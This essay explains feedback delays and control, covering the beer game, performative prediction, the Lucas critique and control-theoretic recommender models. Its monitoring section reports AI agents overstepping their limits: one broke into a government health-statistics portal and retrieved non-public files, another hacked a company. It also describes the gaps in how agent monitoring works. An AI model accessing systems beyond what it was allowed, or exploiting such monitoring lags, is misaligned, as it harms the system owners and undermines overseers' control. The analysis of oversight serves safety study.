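In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed 11 sessions of a board game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they order from the next player up the chain, and the orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

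That single step caused large swings. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a well-tuned ordering rule would have cost. When Sterman fitted a decision rule to the players' orders, he found that they took into account only about a third of the beer already on its way. Afterwards most players blamed the customers, imagining that demand had gone up and down.

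The sample was only 44 people, and the players, unlike real firms, could not discuss their plans. But they made the same mistake as the managers who relax the threshold four times. Both groups forget the corrections they have already made because the results are not yet visible.

### Half an hour and three months

AI agents can act much faster than the people who supervise them. Carlucci and colleagues assume that suspicious behaviour by an internal coding agent reaches a human reviewer in about 30 minutes, a figure from OpenAI. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher reported in March 2026 that the company monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases for human review within that time.

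Half an hour is fast for an organisation, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Carlucci and colleagues also note that the monitoring examines sessions after they end, and that some agents work for hours or a whole day. A harmful action early in a day-long session could therefore go unexamined for most of the day before the half-hour begins. By then, staff may have merged the code and automated systems may have passed it on. One of the study's eight hazards is that an agent works faster than its overseers can detect and respond.

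Delays are much longer where nobody is monitoring the right activity. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach, which occurred on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability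 on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent and three months after the breach occurred.

Several separate delays add up to those 92 days:

- Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed.
- At least 29 more passed before it told the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".
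- The last nine passed inside the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff looked at the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes.

A rule requiring OpenAI to report within 15 days of discovery, as California's law does for serious incidents, would have saved about two weeks. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved about a day and a half. Detecting the breach as it happened would have saved the most time, and the portal's owner was as well placed to do this as OpenAI. The government's investigation therefore also covers why its own systems missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

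Both sides were also slow in other cases. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the same agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of them. An OpenAI agent's break-in at the technology firm Hugging Face became public in July 2026. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat. The half-hour figure applies to coding work that OpenAI already monitored, so it is weak evidence of how soon the company notices what an agent does elsewhere.

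Law changes even more slowly. Leveson points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that broke into the portal.

### Remedies and their costs

Reacting more weakly is the easiest remedy to introduce, but the error lasts longer. Over the first two years, the hypothetical office's monthly errors total about 1,210 at *k* = 0.08 and about 1,010 at *k* = 0.2, despite the swings at the higher setting. Managers who mind swings less than wrongful denials could reasonably choose *k* = 0.2.

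They could do better still by waiting. Suppose they correct half the January error in one step, then leave the threshold alone until they have figures for the first month under the new setting. They repeat this every five months. The error falls from 100 to 50, 25 and 12.5 without any swings, and the two-year total is about 960. Waiting works because each decision takes account of every earlier correction, so the limits for zero delay apply to each five-month round. However, a new problem just after a correction may go unanswered for up to nine months. Managers who keep a careful record of corrections whose effects have not yet appeared in the figures can act more often, but they depend on their estimate of what each correction will do.

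Leading indicators are measurements that change before the final outcome is known, such as complaints to the telephone staff or the results of a monthly audit. If using them cuts the office's delay from four months to one, the largest *k* that avoids swings rises from 0.08 to 0.25. But early figures are often noisy or measure something slightly different from the final outcome. A sensible office would use them for the first small step and adjust how it interprets them when the appeal rulings arrive.

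Another remedy is to put fast inner loops under slow outer ones. The inner loop deals with individual problems quickly, within limits that the outer loop revises from time to time. The safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe, together with the standards that Leveson discusses, form a series of such loops.

| Loop around a coding agent | What it does | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Stops single actions it classes as high-risk | Before the action takes effect |
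| Monitoring and human review | Looks for suspicious behaviour in whole sessions | About 30 minutes after a session |
| Incident reports | Tell the regulator what went wrong | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Risk summaries | Describe catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months |
| Standards and laws | Change what developers must do | Years |

Engineers usually want the inner loop to be several times faster than the outer one, so that the inner loop has settled before the outer loop responds to the results. In the invented office, officials could recheck a sample of denials every day and hold back a doubtful batch of letters, while the managers revised the threshold twice a year.

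A fast loop can only stop what it detects, and a program that checks one action at a time may miss harm that builds up over a hundred harmless-looking ones. The inner loop can also hide a problem from the outer one. If officials catch 80 wrongful denials a month without reporting them, the model looks to managers as if it is working well, so managers need to know how many wrongful denials the officials catch as well as how many get through. The fastest loops around an AI agent belong to its developer. Leveson prefers companies to take responsibility for safety themselves, with government stepping in if they can't or won't. This makes sense given how slow governments are, but it leaves the public dependent on a company's willingness to slow its own work.

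Staged release limits the harm done during the delay but does not shorten it. If a new model handled a tenth of the office's claims, it would issue 120 denials before the first appeal rulings, compared with 1,200 under a full release. But a smaller trial also provides less evidence each month. Detecting a rise in wrongful denials from 2% to 4% takes about 390 audits, which would take 13 months in a trial that produces 30 denials a month. A rise to 10% would show up in about six weeks. Staged release is therefore good at catching serious faults, provided that someone measures the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

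Finally, an organisation can slow the process until its supervision keeps up. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a developer detect when an agent is outpacing its overseers, then reduce its speed or hold back its output. Holding back output is usually less disruptive, because the agent can keep working and only the merging of its code waits for the monitor's result. But speed is a large part of why companies use agents, so a busy team will be tempted to skip the wait. In the invented office, holding every denial letter for two weeks would give officials time to recheck more claims, but it would also leave people unsure of their income for two more weeks.

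### When caution costs more

All this advice assumes that an error stays the same size until someone corrects it, but some errors grow by themselves. Suppose a method of making false claims spreads through online forums, and the number of invalid claims the office pays rises by 10% a month. Each month's error is then 1.1 times the previous month's, minus the correction.

Lawson and Braverman also give the limits for this case. With a four-month delay and 10% growth a month, *k* must lie between 0.10 and about 0.30, so the cautious setting of 0.08 now lets the error grow without limit. At 20% growth the range narrows to between 0.20 and about 0.27. At 25% or more, no value of *k* works, because any correction strong enough to keep up with the growth causes growing swings. With a one-month delay, this limit rises to 100% growth a month. Faster measurement therefore helps far more than a stronger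 reaction when harm spreads quickly.

Economists found similar exceptions to Brainard's rule. *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) separates uncertainty about a policy's effects, which calls for weaker action, from uncertainty about how the economy behaves by itself, which calls for stronger action. Waiting is also risky if a problem may persist or grow.

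Caution can also change what people expect. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) considers a central bank that responds weakly to falling inflation because it is unsure how well interest rates work. Businesses and households foresee the weak response and expect lower inflation, which pushes inflation down further. In the paper's basic model, when people see the shock coming, the bank moves real interest rates just as far as a bolder bank would, but inflation ends up further from its target. The result comes from a model of inflation, where expectations matter more than usual. It would apply to the invented office only if people who make false claims noticed how slowly it reacts.

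These objections support strong action to stop an error from growing while people investigate. They do not justify swinging the threshold back and forth, because delay makes strong, repeated corrections dangerous whether or not the error is growing. The office could instead pause payments on the suspicious type of claim for a fortnight, then adjust the threshold gently once it had better figures. A pause would harm people whose claims are genuine, so the managers should decide beforehand what evidence justifies one and when it ends.

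The managers would also need to know how fast the error is growing, which is harder to measure than its size. An error of 10 that doubles every month reaches 160 by the time the first four-month-old figure arrives, and that figure shows only 10. If they wait another month for a second figure to estimate the growth, the error will reach 320.

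## Modelling people who respond to the system

The managers of the invented benefits office chose *k*, which sets how strongly they react, using an estimate that one notch of the threshold removes about 10 denials. Such an estimate holds for a boiler because a boiler does not adapt to its controller's policy. Once claimants adapt to the threshold, a notch may remove 5 denials or 20, so a value of *k* that was safe in January may not be safe in June.

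### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model contains equations for how much people consume, invest and charge, with coefficients estimated from past data. Economists compare two policies by running the equations forward under each, which is valid only if the coefficients stay the same under both. But the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy can change the coefficients.

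Consumption is his easiest example. According to a theory of Milton Friedman's, households spend a fixed fraction *c* of the income they expect to last. Out of each extra pound of current income they then spend, on average,

*c* × (variance of lasting income) ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)

Suppose *c* is 0.9 and 80% of the variation in people's incomes has been lasting. Economists will find that households spend 72 pence of an extra pound. If the government then starts to vary taxes from year to year, so that only 20% of the variation is lasting, the same households with the same habits will spend 18 pence. The estimate of 72 pence was correct for the earlier period, but it can't be used to judge the new policy.

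Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. He did not dispute that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and corrected them whenever the errors ran in one direction, so they followed the drift without explaining it. Similarly, if the supplier of the invented office's model shows that the model predicted last quarter's invalid claims, the supplier has shown only that it could do so under last quarter's threshold.

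The critique shows that behaviour can shift with policy, but not by how much, and some economists have ignored the critique, arguing that the shift is often small. A designer therefore needs a way to express how strongly people respond and to work out how much response a system can tolerate.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) formalises this effect for machine learning. It replaces the usual assumption of a fixed data distribution with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use.

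Organisations usually cope by retraining on recent data, which closes a loop:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(present θ)

The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

The simplest case has a single number to predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, imagines a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Part of the watching time depends on the video's quality. The rest depends on the prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted time. Suppose quality accounts for 10 minutes and each predicted minute adds *e* minutes. A platform that retrains on what it observes will follow the rule

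next prediction = 10 + *e* × last prediction

| Round | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 | *e* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| Eventually | Settles at 20 | Grows without limit | Settles at 6.7 |

At *e* = 0.5 the prediction settles at 20, because a prediction of 20 produces 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes of watching. At *e* = 1.2 it grows without limit, even though each retraining responds correctly to the latest data. When *e* is negative, people's reactions work against the prediction, as when drivers crowd onto a road that a navigation app predicted would be clear. The prediction settles only if the size of *e* is below 1, which is also Wiener's limit for the gain of a loop that only delays each response.

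For models with many parameters, the condition is

*ρ* = *L* × *β* ÷ *γ* < 1

- *L* is the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Mathematicians measure the movement as if the data were a heap of earth, by how much they would have to carry and how far to turn the old heap into the new one.
- *β* is how much the slope of the loss, which training follows downhill, changes when the data move by one unit.
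- *γ* is the least curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss ties the best model firmly to the data, and a flat one lets it wander.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *ρ*, so if *ρ* is below 1, all starting models converge to the same stable model. In the watching example with squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so *ρ* equals the size of *e*. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold.

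The designer chooses the loss, and so has some influence over *β* and *γ*, but *L* is a property of the people. Hardt shows how large that influence can be. If the platform adds a penalty for large predictions, the rule becomes (10 + *e* × last prediction) ÷ (1 + *δ*), where *δ* is the strength of the penalty. At *e* = 1.2 and *δ* = 0.5, the prediction settles at 33 minutes instead of growing without limit. Visitors will watch for 50 minutes, so the prediction stays too low. But the prediction for a video worth 20 minutes on quality alone will settle at 67. If *e* is the same for every video, the predictions therefore put the videos in the right order, which is good enough for ranking. The right order would not be enough for the invented office if a claimant or a tribunal asked how likely a claim was to be invalid.

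Hardt also shows how to calculate *e* from two rounds of retraining. In the middle column above, the prediction rises by 12 and then by 14.4, so *e* = 14.4 ÷ 12 = 1.2. This works only if nothing else changes between the rounds. An office that retrains every six months could easily mistake the start of a recession for the claimants' response to its model.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that sampling error in one round's model changes the data for the next round, so a confidence interval that allows only for the latest sample can be too narrow. In the watching example, the standard error eventually grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − *e*²), which is 1.15 at *e* = 0.5 and 2.3 at *e* = 0.9. So a loop close to its limit, which is already slow to settle, is also hard to measure precisely.

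### Stable is not the same as good

A stable model can be a problem because its results give people no reason to change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital prediction model. One estimates a patient's risk of being readmitted soon. A high estimate prompts extra care, which may prevent the readmission and make the prediction look wrong. The other estimates a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. Someone who judged the two models by their accuracy would prefer the second.

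Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own predictions help produce. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With illustrative figures, suppose the probability of an event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict.

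The two models are close together when people respond only weakly. The loss measures only prediction error, so neither model reflects whether the event is desirable. If the event were a loan default, the optimal model would cause more defaults than the stable one. The manager of the hypothetical office therefore needs the limit on wrongful denials as well as a stable model.

### What happens at a threshold

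The condition on *ρ* requires a small change in the model to produce only a small change in the data. Organisations break it whenever they act on a cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case with no stable model, which a hypothetical school can illustrate. The school predicts its pupils' chance of graduating and gives extra help if the prediction is below 50%. Every pupil who gets help graduates, and no one else does. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps everyone and they all graduate. Retraining moves the prediction to 100%, so the school stops helping and nobody graduates. Retraining then returns the prediction to 0%, and the cycle repeats. *L* is infinite here because moving the prediction from 50% to 49.9% reverses the result.

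The best prediction for these pupils is 0%, which gets them all through school and is wrong about every one of them.

When responses are smooth but strong, a stable model may exist but be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once *ρ* exceeds 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no fast algorithm.

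Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the organisation switch at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In the hypothetical school, a mixture that predicts 49% half the time and 51% half the time is very nearly stable. Half the pupils get help and graduate, and the mixture's average squared error is 0.260, compared with 0.250 for the best fixed prediction on the same results.

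Such mixtures exist however people respond, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Farina and Perdomo prove this using no-regret algorithms. Over time, the average loss of such an algorithm becomes as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even if the data react to everything the algorithm does. Drawing with equal probability from all the models the algorithm used gives a mixture that meets the definition of stability almost word for word. Ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most machine learning, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex.

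The drawback is the number of models that the organisation has to try out on real people. If ε is the gap from perfect stability that it will tolerate, this number grows with 1/ε² for convex losses in general. Later in 2026, Farina and Perdomo, in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced it to about *d* log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of parameters. Each deployment shows in which direction the loss falls, which rules out a large part of the remaining range of parameters. The next deployment tests a point inside what is left. Finally, the method calculates how often to use each model it tried. For high accuracy, no method can do much better. The paper also links the new theory to the old by showing that, if *ρ* is 1 or less, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model.

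For a model with 10 parameters and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 10,000 for the earlier approach. A large platform that updates its model a few dozen times a year could manage 46. The invented office would need more than 15 years because it waits four months to see the results of each deployment. The convexity requirement also generally excludes neural networks, and the paper gives a non-convex loss for which no mixture is close to stable.

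### Randomising over people

In the hypothetical school, two pupils with identical records can get different treatment because a random draw gave one a prediction of 49% and the other 51%. If the school can help only half of such pupils, this is a lottery among equals, which many people would accept, but the school could hold one openly without a model.

Denying a benefit this way is much harder to defend. Suppose the invented office chooses at random between a strict model and a lenient one for each claim. If a claimant asked why the claim was denied, the office would have to say that it had happened to use the strict model. The tribunal would need to know which model had handled each case, and a denied claimant could apply again and hope to get the lenient model. The mixture's guarantee covers only the average over all claims, so it does not protect someone who makes a single claim.

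The office would also have to decide how often to draw a model. Drawing one for every claim fits the theory only if each claimant reacts to their own result. If advisers study the office's behaviour as a whole, they react to the mixture, so the office would have to keep each model in place long enough for people to adjust to it.

Randomising a milder action avoids most of this. The managers could leave the denial rule unchanged and randomly choose which claims near the threshold get a second review from an official. They would give up the guarantee of stability for the denials themselves, but they would learn how claims on both sides of the threshold turn out.

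### Evidence from schools and search engines

Wisconsin ran a real, less extreme version of the hypothetical school's system. From 2012 to 2023, the Dropout Early Warning System estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time, in the later years before high school, and labelled their risk low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils in four cohorts. The labels separated pupils well, with almost 97% of the low-risk group, 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group graduating on time.

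The team used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels affected graduation. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike except for their label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. The comparison between moderate and high risk used 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off. The estimated effect of a high-risk label instead of a moderate one was a 4.8-point increase in the graduation rate (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimated increase for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

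The labels may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. Farina and Perdomo, in their work on online algorithms, cite the study more confidently, as showing a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cut-off. The estimate is consistent with a jump, but the interval around it includes zero. The mathematics gives stronger grounds for worrying about thresholds than the Wisconsin study does.

A weak response would not be surprising, because the people who had to respond were mostly school counsellors with limited help to offer. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* it never prescribed what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. An earlier randomised trial of a similar system, in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, found slightly less chronic absence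 after a year and no other effect. The loop in Wisconsin was also slow. The model for 2020–21 learned from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so any effect of a label took at least five years to reach the training data.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that schools could have chosen pupils just as well using information about schools and districts, without individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. When circumstances determine the outcome to that extent, a model of how individuals respond to their scores may be the wrong one to build.

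The invented office would struggle to gather even as much evidence as Wisconsin did. The 1,888 pupils near Wisconsin's cut-off were about 0.9% of the total. If the same share of the office's claims fell near its threshold, it would collect 88 a month and need 21 months to match that sample. Its estimate would then have the same wide margin of error.

People respond much more visibly on a search page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured how far a search engine can steer its users by changing the order of results (*An engine not a camera*, 2024). They had no access to the engine, so 85 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted each page of results, sometimes rearranged it, and displayed it after a delay too short to notice. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them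 on Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. It lost more than half its clicks when swapped with the third. In searches with shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks from the combined effect of moving down one place and having advertisements and boxes shown above it.

In every arrangement, the result listed first got the most clicks. Each order was therefore close to stable. Retraining the engine on clicks would have reinforced whichever of these rankings it started with. Google's usual order was still the best by one test, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were listed first. Finding this out required trying the other orders.

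The volunteers were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, so the percentages may not apply to the general public. However, the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain. More importantly, the experiment measured only immediate reactions. It assumed that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how someone behaves in the next. Over months, people might lose trust in a worse engine, or a recommender might change what they want to see, and an experiment that picks a new order for every search cannot detect either effect.

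### Choosing a model of people

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies methods by how much the designer knows about how people respond. In practice, the designer chooses among four approaches.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it needs | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | A change in the system always has the same effect, such as 10 denials per notch | Results from at least two settings, with little else changing | People learn, or the change is larger than any before |
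| Best response | People know the rule and do whatever suits them best | What people want, and what it costs them to change | Many people do not know the rule or cannot afford to react |
| Learned simulator | Responses to past settings predict responses to new ones | Records from many different settings | Settings unlike those in the records |
| No model | Each trial shows its own results | Permission to try things on real people, and quick measurement | Slow feedback, or trials that harm people |

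The best-response approach addresses Lucas's critique most directly, because it models what people want and recalculates their behaviour for each policy. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction avoids this step by assuming that the response is smooth. Suppose that avoiding a flag is worth £200 to a claimant in the invented office, and that lowering the risk score by one point costs £40 in time and paperwork. Everyone up to five points above the threshold will then lower their score to get below it. Managers who foresee this can lower the threshold by five points and flag the same people as before.

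That correction works only if all the claimants respond. Someone who has never heard of the threshold, and whose score was three points below the old one, is now two points above the new one. The office will flag that person but not a better-advised claimant who started with the same score. A best-response model thus tends to shift the burden onto people who do not behave as it assumes, and in a benefits office these are likely to be the people with the least help.

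Designers must also decide whether people who change a model's inputs also change the outcome it predicts. In a credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants alter items such as their number of open credit lines, and assumed that this left their chance of default unchanged. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict success at school. The purchase makes the prediction worse if nobody reads the books, but improves the outcome if the children do. In the second case, a model that treats the purchase as cheating will penalise a real improvement.

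A designer can learn a simulator from records without a theory of what people want. If the simulator is accurate enough, the designer can try hundreds of thresholds on it without affecting a real claim. But the Lucas critique applies to the simulator as much as to the equations Lucas had in mind. An office that has kept its threshold between 60 and 70 has no records of how claimants behave at 90, and a close fit to the old data cannot make up for that. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about methods that assume a particular form for the response, whose guarantees are only as reliable as that assumption.

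Doing without a model of how people respond avoids wrong assumptions about them, and Farina and Perdomo's mixtures give this approach a guarantee. The basic theory still assumes that people's reactions to each deployed model are unaffected by earlier ones. But a claimant whom the office wrongly denied in March may not apply in June, however much the model has improved. The paper on online algorithms extends the guarantee to responses that depend on the whole history of models. The organisation must still run the trials, and in the invented office, claimants in a bad trial go without money.

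An office should combine the approaches according to how much harm each mistake would do. It could model people's response as fixed for small steps, which change incentives little, and test a larger change on part of the country before adopting it everywhere. Officials, like claimants, adapt to a model, so the trial should include them too. Managers can also check for best responses in data they already hold. If claimants have learned where the threshold is, scores will pile up just below it and thin out just above. This pattern can appear within a month, well before the first appeal ruling, and would be a warning that the next notch will not remove 10 denials.

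## Recommender systems as a test of the control approach

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting what that person will click on, watch or share. What people see can change their opinions, and their opinions affect what they click on next. Control theorists have modelled this loop more fully than any other between an AI system and its users. Other researchers have altered the feeds of thousands of users and measured the effects, so the models can be checked against evidence.

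### What moves an opinion

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, represent a user's opinion on a topic as a number. Zero is neutral, and positive and negative numbers stand for the two sides. The opinion *x* of user *i* changes at the rate

sum over neighbours *j* of *g*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) + (*u*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)

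- The sum is the pull of other people. The weight *g*ᵢⱼ is how strongly user *j* influences user *i*.
- The middle term is the pull of an anchoring belief *b*ᵢ, which the user holds inwardly and tends to return to. The weight *a*ᵢ is the strength of the anchor.
- The last term is the pull of the recommended content, whose stance is *u*ᵢ. Content that matches the user's present opinion has no effect.

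With several topics, a further term lets a change of opinion on one topic shift opinions on related ones.

The recommender is the controller, and *u* is its control action. Mariano and Frasca score the recommender at every moment and add up the scores over time. The score includes *w*ₑ*xu* for engagement, which is largest when the content and the user's opinion are both strong and on the same side. This term is a proxy, with the usual weaknesses of proxies. The score subtracts *w*_d(*x* − baseline)² for drift, where the baseline is the opinion the user would settle on without recommendations. It also subtracts *w*ₚ*x*² for polarisation, *w*ᵤ*u*² for strong content, and a penalty for showing very different content to neighbours.

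### One user and two recommenders

This example has a single user with no neighbours, an anchoring belief of 0.2 and an anchor of strength 0.5. The user's opinion, *x*, starts at 0.2 and changes at the rate 0.5(0.2 − *x*) + (*u* − *x*). Engagement has a weight of 4 and strong content a weight of 1. All the weights here are invented.

An engagement-seeking recommender picks the content that scores best at that moment. It maximises 4*xu* − *u*², so it chooses *u* = 2*x*, which is content twice as strong as the user's opinion. The opinion then changes at the rate 0.1 + 0.5*x*, which is positive from the start and increases with the opinion, so the opinion never settles. The equations place no limit on how extreme content can be. If real content can be no more extreme than 1, the opinion settles at 0.73, where the anchor balances the content.

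A second recommender has an objective that covers future steps and includes a drift penalty with a weight of 10. The standard optimal-control calculation gives the rule *u* = 0.68 − *x*. Under this rule, the content becomes milder as the user becomes more extreme, which is negative feedback like that of a thermostat.

| Time | Engagement only | Engagement only, content limited to 1 | With drift penalty |
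|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Even the second recommender shifts the user's opinion by half of its original value, because the extra engagement justifies some drift. A unit of time in the equations could equally be a day or a year.

### When the goal has the wrong weights

For an opinion *x*, the best momentary score the engagement-seeking recommender can get is *w*ₑ²*x*² ÷ 4*w*ᵤ, or 4*x*² in the example. The penalties for drift and polarisation also grow with *x*². If the reward grows faster than the penalties, a more extreme user is always worth more to the platform. Mariano and Frasca therefore require

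*w*_d + *w*ₚ > *w*ₑ² ÷ (4*w*ᵤ)

The drift-penalising recommender passes because its penalty of 10 exceeds the required 4. The required penalty grows with the square of the engagement weight, so doubling the weight from 4 to 8 would raise the requirement to 16, and the same recommender would fail. When weights differ between users and topics, the designer can guarantee a pass by checking that the smallest penalties are large enough for the largest engagement weight.

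In July 2026 the same two researchers examined what can go wrong outside this condition, in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. They constructed five kinds of failure:

- An optimal policy exists, but opinions grow without limit under it.
- There is a best possible score that no policy reaches. In their example, the score improves the more slowly the recommender lets an opinion fade, but a recommender that never lets it fade loses the whole benefit.
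- Reward and penalty cancel exactly, so the score no longer depends on how extreme people are. This would happen to the single user above with an anchoring belief of 0 and a drift penalty of 4.
- The recommender can correct for people's anchoring beliefs, but the correction leaves the runaway growth in place.
- No constant correction of that kind exists.

The July paper also adds a penalty for content that is far from the user's present opinion, but this helps only a little to prevent runaway drift. In the one-user example, it lowers the drift penalty needed from 4, but never below 3, however large the added penalty is. The platform still gains when it shows people content that matches their opinions and they come to hold those opinions more strongly.

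The condition depends only on weights that the designer chooses, not on the strength of anchors and friendships, so a platform could check its objective without measuring any users. This is a useful result, but it holds only when opinions follow these linear equations and scores are built from squares and products. Commercial recommenders mostly rank by predicted clicks and viewing instead.

Calculating the optimal recommendations, however, requires all those strengths as well as everybody's current opinion on every topic. In September, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* relaxed part of this requirement with recommenders that use only opinions from a user's own group and adjacent groups. Mariano and Frasca tested them on 20 simulated users with three topics. They set the anchors between 0.25 and 0.35 rather than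 taking those values from data.

### Fairness pursued over time

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, consider both the people who make content and those who consume it. They argue that pursuing fairness over time can improve a recommender's overall performance, so fairness does not simply trade off against performance.

The main example has three creators and three groups of users, with 100, 100 and 10 members. Both large groups rate Creator 1 at 0.9. The small group rates Creator 2 at 0.9 and Creator 1 at 0.2. No group rates Creator 3 highly. A recommender that shows everyone their favourite gives Creator 2 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8%. Creators who get less than about 10% of recommendations tend to leave, so Creator 2 probably leaves and the small group's best option falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

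De Pasquale and colleagues compare two remedies. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of recommendations keeps Creator 2 but also means recommending Creator 3 to people who do not want it. Guaranteeing each creator a share in proportion to how much users value their work keeps Creator 2 with fewer unwanted recommendations.

In this example, fairness clearly benefits the small group but hardly changes the total rating. The ratings of all 210 users add up to 189 at first and 182 once Creator 2 has left. To give Creator 2 an 88% chance of staying, the recommender must give it 12% of recommendations, which means showing it to about 15 people in the second group who prefer Creator 1. The total is then about 181. A larger overall gain would need another effect, such as users leaving when their recommendations are poor or creators improving with support, both of which De Pasquale and colleagues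 discuss.

In their example of political opinions, users have no anchor and move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever they see. A recommender that shows everyone the extreme nearest to their own view drives the whole population to the two ends of the scale. Mixing in random content prevents this, but in the simulations it reduces engagement.

The part of their account closest to established engineering is a rule for meeting exposure targets. Suppose a platform wants a group of creators to receive a certain exposure by the end of the month. For each ranking, it calculates

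adjusted score = predicted relevance + *γ* × (exposure due by now − exposure received so far)

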